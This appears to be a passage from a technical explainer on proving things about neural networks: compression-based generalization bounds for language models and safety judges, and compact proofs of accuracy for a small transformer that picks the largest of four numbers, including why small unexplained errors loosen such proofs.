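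The remedy is to cover every network that training could have chosen. There are at most 2ᴷ networks with a K-bit description, so the chance that any of them is off by more than t is at most 2ᴷe^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for t gives

true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

with probability at least 1 − δ. For a description of K = 1 million bits, n = 10 million examples and δ = 1%, the gap is about 0.19. A network with 5% training error would then have a true error of at most 24%. If the network has a million weights and the description simply lists them at 32 bits each, the gap comes to 1.05 and the bound is vacuous. Halving the gap takes four times as many examples or a quarter of the bits.

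The engineer has to fix the coding scheme before seeing the data, but can train the network in any way. Descriptions may differ in length, as long as none is the beginning of another. The formula is then a PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). These bounds start from a prior probability for each network, chosen before training, and the gap they allow grows as training moves away from the prior. Here, a network with a K-bit description has a prior probability of about 2⁻ᴷ.

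For years such bounds were vacuous for neural networks of any practical size. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) credits Dziugaite and Roy with a non-vacuous bound in 2017, for a small handwritten-digit classifier with randomised weights. Zhou and colleagues then obtained one for an ImageNet classifier by using off-the-shelf compression. According to *Bound to Disagree* (2026), they reasoned that a network should generalize well if it keeps its performance when compressed.

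A held-out test set gives a much tighter bound. The network is fixed before the test, so K drops out of the formula, and 10 million fresh examples reduce the gap to about 0.0005. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) gives two reasons to use compression anyway: labelled data may be too scarce to set any aside, and a held-out score doesn't show which properties of a network made it generalize.

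### Bounds for language models

For language models, the error is usually the average next-token loss, where the loss on each token is −log₂ of the probability the model gave it. A loss of 3 bits corresponds to choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The formula requires a loss with an upper limit, which this one lacks, so researchers cap it by mixing a small share of random guessing into the model's predictions.

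Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, with up to nearly a billion parameters. They counted each document as one example, so they had few examples and had to compress the models severely. They described each compressed model by a random seed for the starting weights and a short list of numbers from which a fixed rule generates every change training made to those weights. The compressed models with non-vacuous bounds wrote ungrammatical text.

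In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) treated each token, instead of each document, as a data point. Tokens depend on the ones before them, so they used an inequality that allows for this. With 1.2 trillion tokens, they only had to round the weights of Meta's LLaMA2 models to 2 bits each, without changing the training. The table gives their bounds on the loss and on how often the model's top guess is wrong.

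| Model | Loss (bits per token) | Top guess wrong |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, 7 billion parameters | ≤ 4.28 | ≤ 47.5% |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion parameters | ≤ 4.51 | ≤ 47.9% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion parameters | ≤ 6.39 | ≤ 58.3% |
| Random guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

The largest model has the weakest bound because its description is longest. At 2 bits per weight, the formula gives a gap of roughly 6 percentage points for the smallest model's top guesses and 20 for the largest model's. Subtracting these gaps from the bounds suggests that the largest model made fewer errors on the data, about 38% compared with 41% for the smallest.

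These bounds limit the loss averaged over possible next tokens in the contexts that occur in the data, so they don't cover new contexts. The result still goes beyond simple word statistics. On another dataset, Lotfi and colleagues proved a bound of 7.6 bits per token for a small GPT-2 model, while the best they could prove for models that predict from counts of short token sequences was 10.5.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the inequality for models whose loss varies little from token to token. They studied models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of training compute. In their worked example, with 3 bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000, the gap is at most about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). Adding a training loss of around 2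 nats gives a bound of about 3.8, compared with 11 for random guessing. On the Pythia family of open models, at 4 bits per weight, the bound improved with model size. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because rounding its weights damaged it too much.

A description that lists rounded weights still grows in proportion to the number of weights. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by describing how a model learned. A "student" model generates numbered batches of text using reproducible random numbers. A "teacher" trained on real data picks one batch, the student trains on it, and the process repeats. The description is the list of picks, which is enough to rerun the training and recover the student exactly. Each pick takes few bits to record when the student's predictions are already close to the teacher's.

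Qiu and colleagues report a gap of 0.26 nats per character for a 247-million-parameter model that predicts text one character at a time. Guessing uniformly among the 96 characters would give a loss of 4.56 nats. The gap isn't comparable with 1.8 nats per token, because a token usually spans several characters. They also computed bounds for models of up to a billion parameters, and these are tighter than the bounds from 4-bit rounding, even on the generous assumption that rounding doesn't worsen the model's predictions.

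Writing out the description is usually impractical, because the time to find each pick grows exponentially with the disagreement between teacher and student. Qiu and colleagues instead estimate its length from a simulated run that takes 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training. The bound requires only that a description of that length exist, and it applies to the student, not the teacher, just as the earlier bounds apply to the rounded models and not necessarily to the originals.

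### Describing only the last step of training

A fine-tuned model can be described in far fewer bits by starting from the model it was trained from. Anything fixed independently of the data adds no bits, so the description only needs to include the changes made in fine-tuning. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies this to models trained on problems whose answers a program can check.

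Lamb and colleagues use the same idea for safety judges, language models that label another model's responses as safe or unsafe. In one configuration, they fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter judge by adjusting only one number in each of its 32 layers. They round each number to 2 bits and store one 16-bit scale for all of them, for a total of 80 bits. With 10,000 labelled examples and δ = 5%, the simple formula above would give a gap of about 5 percentage points, but they use a tighter formula. Across five judges and four benchmarks, the tightness of the bounds depended more on the complexity of the fine-tuning than on the size of the underlying model.

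This bound limits how often the judge disagrees with the labels, a quantity closer to safety than next-token loss. It depends on the labels being correct. The underlying model must also be independent of the examples used for the bound, so the result could be invalid if the model's earlier training data included some of them.

### Rare inputs and other distributions

Ruling out rare failures takes a very large number of examples when descriptions have realistic lengths. If a network with a K-bit description makes no errors on n training examples, the same counting argument limits its failure rate to (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n. With K = 0 and δ = 5%, this is the 3/n rule. With a million-bit description, ruling out a failure rate above one in a million takes about 700 billion error-free examples instead of 3 million. Even the 80-bit judge would need 58 million.

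Smoothing can help with a rare input because the user can compute a certificate for it when it arrives. As with any proof of local robustness, the certified label may still be wrong.

Like the 3/n rule, generalization bounds hold only for the sampled distribution. Lamb and colleagues' guarantee requires the monitored model's weights, its system prompt (the standing instructions from its operator) and the mix of user requests to stay as they were when the examples were collected. If a change to any of these alters the distribution, someone has to recompute the bound. The examples may include known attacks, but the bound doesn't cover new kinds of attack.

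Generalization bounds for pretrained language models are also limited because they bound the model's loss on natural text. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the text a model generates may matter more than this loss. A model could predict web pages very well and still give dangerous instructions to the few users who ask for them.

### Short descriptions without explanations

Compression bounds show that a short description of a network is enough for a guarantee, even if nobody understands the network. The 80 bits that describe a safety judge's fine-tuning don't explain how the judge recognises a dangerous answer, and the 8 billion weights underneath remain unexplained. The bound doesn't need an explanation because the error is measured directly on a sample of examples. Compact proofs use no sample, so they have to derive the error from the weights.

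*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) brings the two approaches closer by counting concepts instead of bits. If a model's behaviour depends on a pool of P concepts from a dictionary of m, the term K ln 2 becomes at most P ln(em/P), where e ≈ 2.718. For 1,000 concepts out of 100,000, this is about 5,600, the same value K ln 2 would have for a description of about 8,100 bits. With a million examples and a loss between 0 and 1, this adds about 0.05 to the gap. The bound also includes the performance lost when the concepts replace the model's activations, and an allowance for anything the pool leaves out. A small pool therefore gives a tight bound only if it accounts for nearly all of the model's performance.

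## Proving the accuracy of a transformer that picks the largest number

Gross and colleagues tested compact proofs on a very easy task, outputting the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They kept the task small because formally verifying even ordinary software takes a great deal of work. They first wanted to know whether any proof about the network's average performance could take less computation than running it on every input.

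### The network and what it learned

The network has a vocabulary of 64 tokens, one per number, and turns each token into a vector of width 32. It has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP, and it makes its prediction at the last position. It has 8,320 weights in total. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random seeds, each on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible. Training took under an hour on an ordinary processor. On average, the trained networks answer 99.92% of all possible sequences correctly.

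The softmax in the attention head is the only nonlinear step, so the logits split into a few separate terms. Leaving out the effects of position, they are

logits = a₁·OV(t₁) + a₂·OV(t₂) + a₃·OV(t₃) + a₄·OV(t₄) + direct(t₄).

Here t₁ to t₄ are the four numbers in the sequence. The QK circuit determines the attention weights a₁ to a₄, which add up to 1. OV(t) is the list of 64 logits that the head would contribute if it attended only to t. The last term is the direct path, which is the last number's contribution through the residual stream without passing through the head.

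The QK circuit, the OV circuit and the direct path each amount to a 64-by-64 table, computed by multiplying weight matrices. The QK table, for example, lists the raw attention score from each possible last number to each number it might attend to. Two smaller tables hold the effects of a number's position in the sequence.

Gross and colleagues worked out the algorithm by inspecting these tables for one network and then measured the same quantities in all 151. The raw attention score hardly depends on the last number, but it rises by about 1.24 for each increase of 1 in the number the head attends to. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so each number gets about e^1.24 ≈ 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. In the sequence 50, 47, 47, 47, the 50 gets about 40 times as much attention as each 47, or 93% of the total.

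The OV circuit then copies the number that the head attends to. In most rows of the OV table, the number's own logit is the largest and exceeds the others by about 22 on average. Copying fails for numbers below about 7, but this only matters when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.012% of sequences. The direct path and the position tables have small entries and contribute little. Setting the position effects on attention to zero changed the average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%.

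### From an interpretation to a proof

Gross told AXRP that the programs that compute the bounds are functions in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks. The arguments that the bounds hold for any weights are on paper for now, although a proof assistant could check them. Gross and colleagues only had to write each argument once, and then ran its program on all 151 networks. If a network had learned a different algorithm, the program would have returned a low but still valid bound.

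Gross and colleagues handle the position effects by worst-case ablation. They look at how much each of the four positions could favour a wrong answer through the OV circuit. The attention weights add up to 1, so the total effect is a weighted average of the four values and cannot exceed the largest. The program assumes this largest value for every sequence. This is too pessimistic for almost all of them, but it doesn't loosen the bound much because the values are small. The interpretation is useful here because it identifies parts of the network that can be bounded this crudely.

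To find the proofs, Gross first set a limit on computation, for example that it grow no faster than the cube of the vocabulary size. He then looked for the case distinctions that captured the most variation within that limit. This produced 102 proof strategies: brute force, one cubic proof and 100 variants of a sub-cubic proof.

Gross and colleagues estimate the length of the brute-force proof, which covers all 64⁴ sequences one by one, at 2⁴⁷ operations.

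### The cubic proof

The network is right about a sequence if the correct number's logit is higher than the logit of every wrong number w. The head's contribution to this lead is

(v(t₁)e^{s(t₁)} + … + v(t₄)e^{s(t₄)}) / (e^{s(t₁)} + … + e^{s(t₄)}),

where s(t) is the raw attention score of t, and v(t) is how much attending to t favours the correct number over w. The simplest way to bound a weighted average is to put all the weight on the lowest value. This gives a bound of 0% accuracy, because a network that paid no attention to the largest number could not output it. The proof therefore has to keep track of how the attention weights depend on the numbers.

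It does so with a fact about softmax. Suppose two of the positions hold different numbers x and y, and let A and B be what the other two positions add to the top and bottom of the fraction. The head's contribution is then

(A + v(x)e^{s(x)} + v(y)e^{s(y)}) / (B + e^{s(x)} + e^{s(y)}).

If both positions held x, it would be

(A + 2v(x)e^{s(x)}) / (B + 2e^{s(x)}) = (A/2 + v(x)e^{s(x)}) / (B/2 + e^{s(x)}),

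and likewise for y. Adding the tops and the bottoms of these two halved fractions gives back the fraction for the mixed sequence. When two fractions have positive bottoms, the fraction formed by adding tops and bottoms always lies between them. So the lead on the mixed sequence is at least as large as the smaller of the leads on the two sequences with repeated numbers.

Gross and colleagues call a sequence "pure" if it contains only its largest number, its last number and at most one other. Checking the pure sequences is enough to prove results about all the others. For example, if the network is right about 50, 12, 12, 7 and about 50, 31, 31, 7, it must also be right about 50, 12, 31, 7. In the full argument, they also account for position effects and show that the program only needs to try two of the possible orders.

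The program goes through every combination of the largest number, the last number, and how many of the other positions hold numbers smaller than the largest. For each combination, it tests every possible smaller number. Suppose the largest number is 50, the last is 7, and two of the other three positions hold smaller numbers. The program tests each number from 0 to 49. If 48 of these 50 pass, the network is right whenever both positions hold numbers from those 48. There are three ways to choose the two positions, so the 50 tests prove the network right on 3 × 48² = 6,912 of the 7,500 sequences of this kind.

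The program makes about 179,000 tests. Each one takes little computation because the program multiplies out the tables once and then looks up the entries. The whole proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly 4 million times fewer than brute force. By Gross and colleagues' count, that is enough to run the network on only four sequences. The average accuracy bound over the 151 networks is 95.3%.

This proof also gives more information than an average would. It identifies particular sequences on which the network is certain to be right, because the program counts a sequence as correct only if it belongs to a group that passed.

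The cubic proof also works for longer sequences. Gross and colleagues trained further networks to pick the largest of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, and the average accuracy bounds were 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%. Each bound took less than two minutes to compute, although brute force would require far too much computation for 20 numbers. With 10 numbers, doubling the vocabulary to 128 increased the number of operations from 2²⁸ to 2³¹, the factor of eight expected from a cubic proof, and lowered the bound to 88.2%.

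### Grouping the smaller numbers

A proof that grows more slowly than the cube of the vocabulary size cannot check every combination of a largest, a last and a third number. Gross and colleagues instead use what they know about the model's attention to treat many third numbers as one case.

In the most closely studied network, attending to the largest number usually gives the correct answer a lead of at least 7 over every wrong one. Attending to a smaller number can favour a wrong answer by about 43. A number just one below the largest gets about a third as much attention as the largest, so its effect is still about 13, enough to outweigh the lead. The effect falls to about 1.1 at three below and 0.3 at four below, so what the head copies from a number that far below the largest hardly matters.

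The program therefore uses a minimum gap, which can differ from case to case, and groups all the numbers at least that far below the largest. It assumes that each smaller number harms the network's output as much as the worst number in the group would. If the network is still right, the program counts every sequence whose smaller numbers all come from the group as correct. It counts sequences with a smaller number inside the gap as failures. This reduces the 179,000 tests to about 6,300.

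Gaps of 1 to 5 are usually enough. A simple search for the best gaps takes longer than the brute-force proof, but the search doesn't count towards the length of the proof. The proof only has to list the gaps and check that they work. For the same network, the smallest gaps that work would leave out about 6.9% of sequences. The sub-cubic bound is about 30 percentage points below the true accuracy, so most of the loss probably comes from other approximations.

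The direct path's effect depends on the last number and the wrong answer, while the effect of attending to the largest number depends on the largest number and the wrong answer. Adding the two effects for every combination of these three numbers would take 64³ steps. The program can instead find the worst case of each effect separately and add the results, but this loosens the bound.

### The mean+diff trick

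The loss comes from combining worst cases that cannot occur together. Let x be the last number, y the wrong answer and z the largest number. The correct number's lead over y is f(x, y) + g(y, z), where f comes from the direct path and g from the head. The proof must show that this sum is always positive while considering only two variables at a time. In this small made-up example, each variable has two possible values.

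| | y = 1 | y = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| f(x, y) for the two values of x | 10, 12 | 1, 1 |
| g(y, z) for the two values of z | −4, −3 | 4, 5 |

The lowest possible sum of f and g is 10 − 4 = 6 when y = 1 and 1 + 4 = 5 when y = 2, so the true minimum is 5. Adding the lowest value of f to the lowest value of g gives 1 − 4 = −3, so the proof fails. This total combines f at y = 2 with g at y = 1, although both must use the same y. Interval arithmetic fails on ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for the same reason.

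The mean+diff trick moves most of f into the second term before taking the minimum. The average of f over x is 11 when y = 1 and 1 when y = 2. Adding these averages to g gives a minimum of 11 − 4 = 7 when y = 1 and 1 + 4 = 5 when y = 2, so the lower value is 5. What remains of f is its difference from the average, which is never below 10 − 11 = −1. The bound is 5 − 1 = 4, and since this is positive, the proof succeeds. In general,

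f(x, y) + g(y, z) ≥ min over y, z of [mean of f(·, y) + g(y, z)] + min over x, y of [f(x, y) − mean of f(·, y)].

With 64 values per variable, each minimum covers 4,096 combinations, while taking all three variables together would mean checking 262,144. The inequality is valid for any f and g, but it only helps if f varies much less with x than with y. In these networks the direct path mostly gives a fixed advantage to larger answers and depends little on the last number, so the condition holds.

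The trick raises the sub-cubic proof's average accuracy bound from 34.9% to 70.2%, and the proof takes about 2²¹ operations either way. The benefit is smaller for longer sequences. When the model picks the largest of 20 numbers, the trick raises the bound from 48.6% to 56.1%.

### Bounding a product without computing it

A large part of the computation goes into building the tables. The QK table is a product of four matrices, and multiplying them takes a number of steps proportional to v²d, where v is the vocabulary size and d is the width. With the interpretation, it may be possible to avoid this multiplication. If the score depends only on the number attended to, every row of the table is the same, and one list of 64 numbers describes all 4,096 entries.

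Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a table as a sum of simpler tables, each formed by multiplying one column of numbers by one row, and gives each a size called its singular value. In these networks, the first singular value of the QK table averages about 7,800 and the second about 13, so the first simpler table closely approximates the whole QK table. The program can compute this approximation without multiplying out the rest, but it still needs to bound the error.

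Adding the same amount to every raw score leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so only the differences between scores in the same row matter. Gross and colleagues bound these differences with what they call the max row-diff trick. Suppose one row of a matrix A is (2, −1), and the two rows of a matrix B are (3, 5) and (0, 1). The corresponding row of the product is

2·(3, 5) − 1·(0, 1) = (6, 9),

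with a difference of 3. The trick uses only the sizes of the numbers in A and the largest difference within each row of B, which are 2 and 1. It gives 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. This is higher than 3 because it assumes that the two contributions add up, when in fact they partly cancel. For a 64 × 32 matrix times a 32 × 64 matrix, the trick needs about 4,000 steps, while the full product needs about 131,000 multiplications.

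The table compares the main proofs, with results averaged over the 151 networks. Gross and colleagues round the number of operations to the nearest power of two. The last column measures how much of the network each proof leaves unexplained.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
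| Sub-cubic, without mean+diff | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, QK table approximated | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Sub-cubic, direct path approximated | 2²¹ | 63.3% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, both approximated | 2²¹ | 61.0% | 2¹³ |

Approximating the QK table lowers the proved accuracy by less than three percentage points, so the interpretation of the attention scores is accurate enough to replace the table. The max row-diff trick is essential for the direct path. When Gross and colleagues bounded the error there using only singular values, the proof covered about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. The QK approximation also has a limit, because bounding the errors of its four matrices separately lowers the proved accuracy to 31.6%.

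None of these approximations made the proof noticeably shorter at this size, and approximating the QK table made it longer. In theory, the QK approximation replaces a step that takes v²d operations with one that takes vd². With a vocabulary of v = 64 and a width of d = 32, this only halves the step, from about 131,000 operations to 66,000, and the proof must also include a check that the SVD is correct. The advantage would be larger for a network whose vocabulary is much bigger than its width.

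Even then, the total would grow with v²d because of the OV circuit. Gross and colleagues could not find a good bound on the OV table without multiplying it out. They suspect this is partly because they don't understand how the circuit copies numbers. A table that copied all 64 numbers perfectly would need 64 independent directions, but everything the head copies has to pass through a vector of width 32. The trained networks somehow fit the numbers into this space so that the right one usually still gets the highest logit. Without a short description of how they do this, the proof has to check the whole table.

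### Whether understanding made the proofs shorter

To test the link between understanding and proof length, Gross and colleagues define the unexplained dimensionality of a proof as how many numbers would still be needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure were exactly right. Brute force assumes no structure, so it needs 64 logits for each of the 64⁴ sequences, or 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof assumes that the network splits into three large tables and two small ones, which have 12,800 entries in total, close to 2¹⁴.

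Across the 102 strategies, proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tend to be shorter. Gross and colleagues describe this correlation as suggestive, but the number of strategies makes it look stronger than it is. A hundred of them are variants of the sub-cubic proof, so the trend comes mainly from the differences between brute force, the cubic proof and the sub-cubic group. It doesn't hold consistently within that group. For example, approximating the QK table roughly halves the unexplained dimensions of the sub-cubic proof but doubles its length. Part of the correlation also follows from the definition, because a proof has to compute or look up every number it leaves unexplained.

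The second claim is that a more faithful interpretation, one closer to what the network does, gives a tighter bound. Gross and colleagues could test this at a fixed proof length because the same approximation fits some of the 151 networks better than others. They measured the fit by the ratio of the QK table's first singular value to its second. This ratio averages 620, with a standard deviation of 130. They compared it with the tightness of the bound for several strategies.

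The clearest trend was for the strategy that uses singular values to bound the error in the attention scores. The fitted line was

tightness = 0.44 + 0.00020 × ratio, with R² = 0.41,

so the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness between networks. A network one standard deviation above the average would have a bound about 0.026 tighter. Gross and colleagues repeated the fit for longer sequences and the larger vocabulary, and R² ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

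This supports the claim, but the test is narrow. Some correlation was to be expected, since a larger second singular value means a larger error, and this strategy includes the size of that error directly in the bound. The networks also all learned the same algorithm, so the test compares slightly better and slightly worse fits of one correct interpretation. It doesn't show whether the method could distinguish a correct interpretation from a plausible but wrong one.

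Across different kinds of proof, the trend is the opposite, and proofs that use more understanding have looser bounds. Gross and colleagues call this an example of Simpson's paradox, where a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. The shorter proofs rely on simpler approximations, which loosen the bound. Understanding can recover some of this loss. For example, the mean+diff trick doubles the bound at about the same proof length. However, understanding did not recover the full loss in any of the shorter proofs.

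### How far the result goes

The experiment shows that a proof can use knowledge of a trained transformer's algorithm to cover far more inputs than brute force could with the same computation. But Gross and colleagues chose a transformer that would make this easy. It has no MLP, and they left MLPs to later work on modular addition. It also has no layer normalization, which rescales the vector at each position in most language models. "The largest number" has an exact definition, so writing the specification took no effort.

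Gross and colleagues worked out the networks' algorithm with ordinary interpretability methods before they wrote the proofs. The proofs led to no qualitatively new insight about the networks, but they confirmed some details. For example, replacing every row of the direct path's table with the average row hardly changes the bound, so the direct path must depend very little on the last number.

A search for short proofs might not have found the whole algorithm either. The proof that approximates the QK table needs the table to be close to a single column times a single row. A person can summarise the circuit as "attend more to larger numbers" because the column is also almost constant and the row rises almost in a straight line, but the proof doesn't need either fact. Gross and colleagues point out that an automated search for short proofs wouldn't need to find these facts until the limit on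 proof length was tight enough to require them.

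## Why small unexplained errors ruin a proof

The shorter proofs about networks that pick the largest number replace part of the network with something simpler and then bound the difference. For the attention scores this difference is tiny, but the bounding method that takes the least computation cuts the average proved accuracy by more than half. Gross and colleagues attribute this loss to structureless errors, which are small leftover terms with no known short description. A sound proof has to allow for the worst way these terms could combine, which is usually far worse than how they actually combine. Gross and colleagues consider this a key obstacle to compact proofs about larger networks.

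### Adding terms with unknown signs

Suppose 1,000 leftover terms, each 0.01 in size, feed into one logit. If they all have the same sign, they add up to 10 or −10. If their signs are as random as coin flips, the terms mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.01 × √1,000 ≈ 0.3 in size. The probability that all 1,000 random signs match is about 10⁻³⁰¹. A network whose correct answer leads by 2 is then safe in practice, but a proof that uses only the sizes of the terms fails because it must allow for a total of 10.

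The problem gets worse with more terms, because the worst case grows in proportion to the number of terms n, while the typical total grows with √n. The ratio between them is √n, which is about 32 for a thousand terms and 1,000 for a million.

A trained network's weights are fixed, so the signs are not random, and adding up the 1,000 numbers gives the true total for one input. But the terms usually change with the input, and adding them up separately for every input amounts to the brute-force proof. A compact proof needs a fact that holds for many inputs at once. It is often easy to find a limit on the size of the terms, but there may be no short rule for their signs.

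### The leftover in the attention scores

The best-documented case is the QK table, the product of four matrices: an embedding matrix for the last number, the query matrix, the key matrix, and an embedding matrix for the number the head attends to. The table has singular values of about 7,800 and 13, so it is almost exactly a single column times a single row.

Multiplying the four matrices together would show that the rest is harmless. Gross told AXRP that this doesn't take too much computation, even for a large network with a vocabulary of 50,000. But when nonlinear functions sit between the matrices, there is no single product to compute, and covering all the ways the nonlinearities might interact takes about as much work as running the network on every input. The QK table is a useful test because its true error is easy to compute. Researchers can compare this error with what a proof could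 establish without multiplying everything out.

Gross and colleagues first remove the main patterns from the matrices by taking the two largest components out of each embedding matrix and the largest one out of each of the query and key matrices. This splits each embedding matrix into three pieces and the query and key matrices into two each, so the full product expands into 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 smaller products. In 35 of them, at least one piece is a single column times a single row, so they take little compute to evaluate exactly. The last one multiplies the four leftovers, whose entries look like random draws from a normal distribution.

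The proof depends on how far this last product can shift one attention score relative to another in the same row. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, the true maximum is 1.85. The entries of the table rise by about 7 each time the attended number goes up by 1, so a shift of 1.85 is about a quarter of a step, too little to make the head attend more to a 49 than to a 50. (The network divides the entries by √32 before the softmax, which gives the increase of 1.24 in the raw attention score.)

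The table shows Gross and colleagues' bounds on this error, where v is the vocabulary size and d is the width of the network. The last column gives each bound divided by 7.

| Method | Computation grows with | Bound on the error | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out | v²d | 1.85 (exact) | 0.3 |
| Max row-diff trick, after multiplying some of the matrices | vd² | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Largest singular value of the whole product | vd² | 10.7 | 1.5 |
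| Largest singular values of the four leftovers | vd² | 43 | 6 |
| Max row-diff trick at every multiplication | vd | 97 | 14 |
| Frobenius norms of the four leftovers | vd | 2,732 | 390 |

The largest singular value of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. Subtracting one entry in a row from another is equivalent to multiplying that row by a vector with one 1, one −1 and zeros elsewhere. This vector has length √2, so the difference is at most √2 times the matrix's largest singular value. The largest singular value of the whole leftover product is about 7.6, which gives the bound of 10.7.

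The four leftovers individually have largest singular values of about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. These multiply to about 30, and the bound becomes 43. This calculation is tight only if some vector gets the maximum stretch from all four matrices in turn. Suppose one matrix stretches north–south distances fourfold and leaves east–west distances unchanged, and a second stretches east–west distances fourfold and leaves north–south distances unchanged. Together they stretch every vector fourfold, but multiplying their largest singular values gives 16.

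The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It takes less computation than the largest singular value and is never smaller, so the bound remains valid. But it combines the stretch in all directions, as if a single vector could receive all of it. The norms of the four leftovers are a little over 10, 4, 4 and 10, and the resulting bound is about 1,500 times the true error.

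The max row-diff trick does much better because it looks at individual entries, although it discards their signs. Using it once, after multiplying some of the matrices, gives a bound of 7.94. Removing a second component from the query and key matrices lowers this to 5.67. Using the trick at all three multiplications discards the signs each time and raises the bound to 97, about 52 times the true error. Each multiplication adds up 32 terms, so if the signs were random, discarding them could loosen the bound by a factor of about √32 ≈ 5.7 each time, or roughly 180 over all three. The actual loosening is smaller but has the same cause.

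### What the loose bound does to the accuracy

The average proved accuracy over the 151 networks is 67.5% with the methods that take vd² operations, but only 31.6% with the recursive trick, which takes only vd operations for this step. Gross and colleagues call the second proof "quadratic" in its treatment of the QK table because the work on the leftovers grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

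The steps in the table explain most of this fall. If the error in the attention scores could be as large as 14 steps, the proof can't rule out that a number 13 below the largest gets more attention than the largest, so it fails on nearly every sequence that contains such a number. Only about 40% of all sequences have every smaller number at least 14 below the largest, and the proof fails on some of these because of its other approximations. With an error of 0.8 steps, the proof loses far fewer sequences, because the sub-cubic proofs already leave out most sequences in which the two largest numbers are very close.

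Bounding the matrices separately guarantees an accuracy of 31.6%. A network that always answered 63 would be right about 6% of the time, so the guarantee establishes something, and Gross and colleagues are a little too harsh in calling it trivial. But the true accuracy is 99.9%, and the attention errors that lower the guarantee by 36 percentage points have almost no effect on what the network does.

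The quadratic proof also saved little computation in these networks, partly because it still multiplies out the OV table. The total fell only from about 2²² operations to 2²¹. The step that the proof shortens would matter more in a wider network, where d² is much larger than d. But a wider network also has more terms in each sum, so discarding their signs would loosen the bound further.

### Growth from layer to layer

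Each layer of a deep network takes the previous layer's output as its input, including any error in it. Suppose each layer can at most triple the size of an error. Most errors may grow much less, but a proof that uses only this limit has to multiply by three at every layer. After ten layers the factor is 3¹⁰ = 59,049, so the proof can guarantee only that an initial error of 0.0001 stays below about 6. If errors actually grew by 10% per layer, the factor would be about 2.6.

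Each layer's approximation also adds a new error of its own. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* expresses this as

error after layer l ≤ K × (error after layer l − 1) + new error at layer l,

where K is the layer's Lipschitz constant, the most by which it can magnify a difference between two inputs. With K = 3 and a new error of δ at each of ten layers, the bound comes to (3¹⁰ − 1)/2 × δ, or about 29,500δ. To keep the total below 1, each layer's approximation would have to be accurate to about 0.00003.

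The paper applies the formula to crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on several layers of a network at once. Early in the project, Gross told AXRP that the bounds would almost certainly be vacuous unless the crosscoder had nearly as many features as there were data points. The finished paper reports non-vacuous bounds within a single MLP layer but not for a whole model, partly because errors grow between layers and partly because a crosscoder leaves much of the network's computation unexplained, which makes the new errors large to begin with.

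Multiplying worst cases over layers loosens the bounds in interpretability-based proofs, and automated verifiers' bounds loosen in a similar way. Verifiers can often tighten theirs again by branching over a small region of inputs, but a bound on average performance has to cover the whole input distribution.

### Idle parts and busy parts

In the interview, Gross distinguished two sources of small errors. Some parts of a network do nothing useful, and their contributions average out to roughly zero. Other parts do something important elsewhere in the network and interfere slightly with the behaviour under study. An engineer might be able to delete the useless parts, but deleting the others would damage the functions they serve.

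In the QK table, the query and key matrices serve only to compute attention scores, so whatever remains in them after removing the main pattern is probably idle. But the embedding matrices also feed the OV circuit, which has to tell all 64 numbers apart to copy the right one. Part of the apparent noise in the attention scores is therefore information that the OV circuit needs.

Gross illustrates interference with random vectors. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles. The dot product of two random vectors of length 1 typically has a size of about one over the square root of the number of dimensions, which is 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. A network can therefore represent a million features in such a space, each with its own direction, and reading off one feature will pick up only a little of any other.

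The obvious way to prove that the overlaps are all small in a particular set of a million 10,000-dimensional vectors is to compute the dot product of every pair. There are about 500 billion pairs and each takes 10,000 multiplications, for a total of 5 × 10¹⁵, although writing the vectors down takes only 10¹⁰ numbers. Gross said that doing this substantially faster for randomly chosen vectors would mean solving open problems in theoretical computer science. Even if every overlap is proven to be small, the overlaps can still add up. If 100 other features are active at once and each overlaps by 0.01, in the worst case the overlaps could all have the same sign and add up to 1, as much as the feature itself.

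### Noise or missing structure

So far the leftovers have counted as noise because nobody has found a pattern in them. They may still have one, in which case the right response would be to find it. Gross and colleagues tested for a pattern by replacing the entries of the four leftover matrices with random values and multiplying the matrices together. If the originals are noise, the replacement should make no difference.

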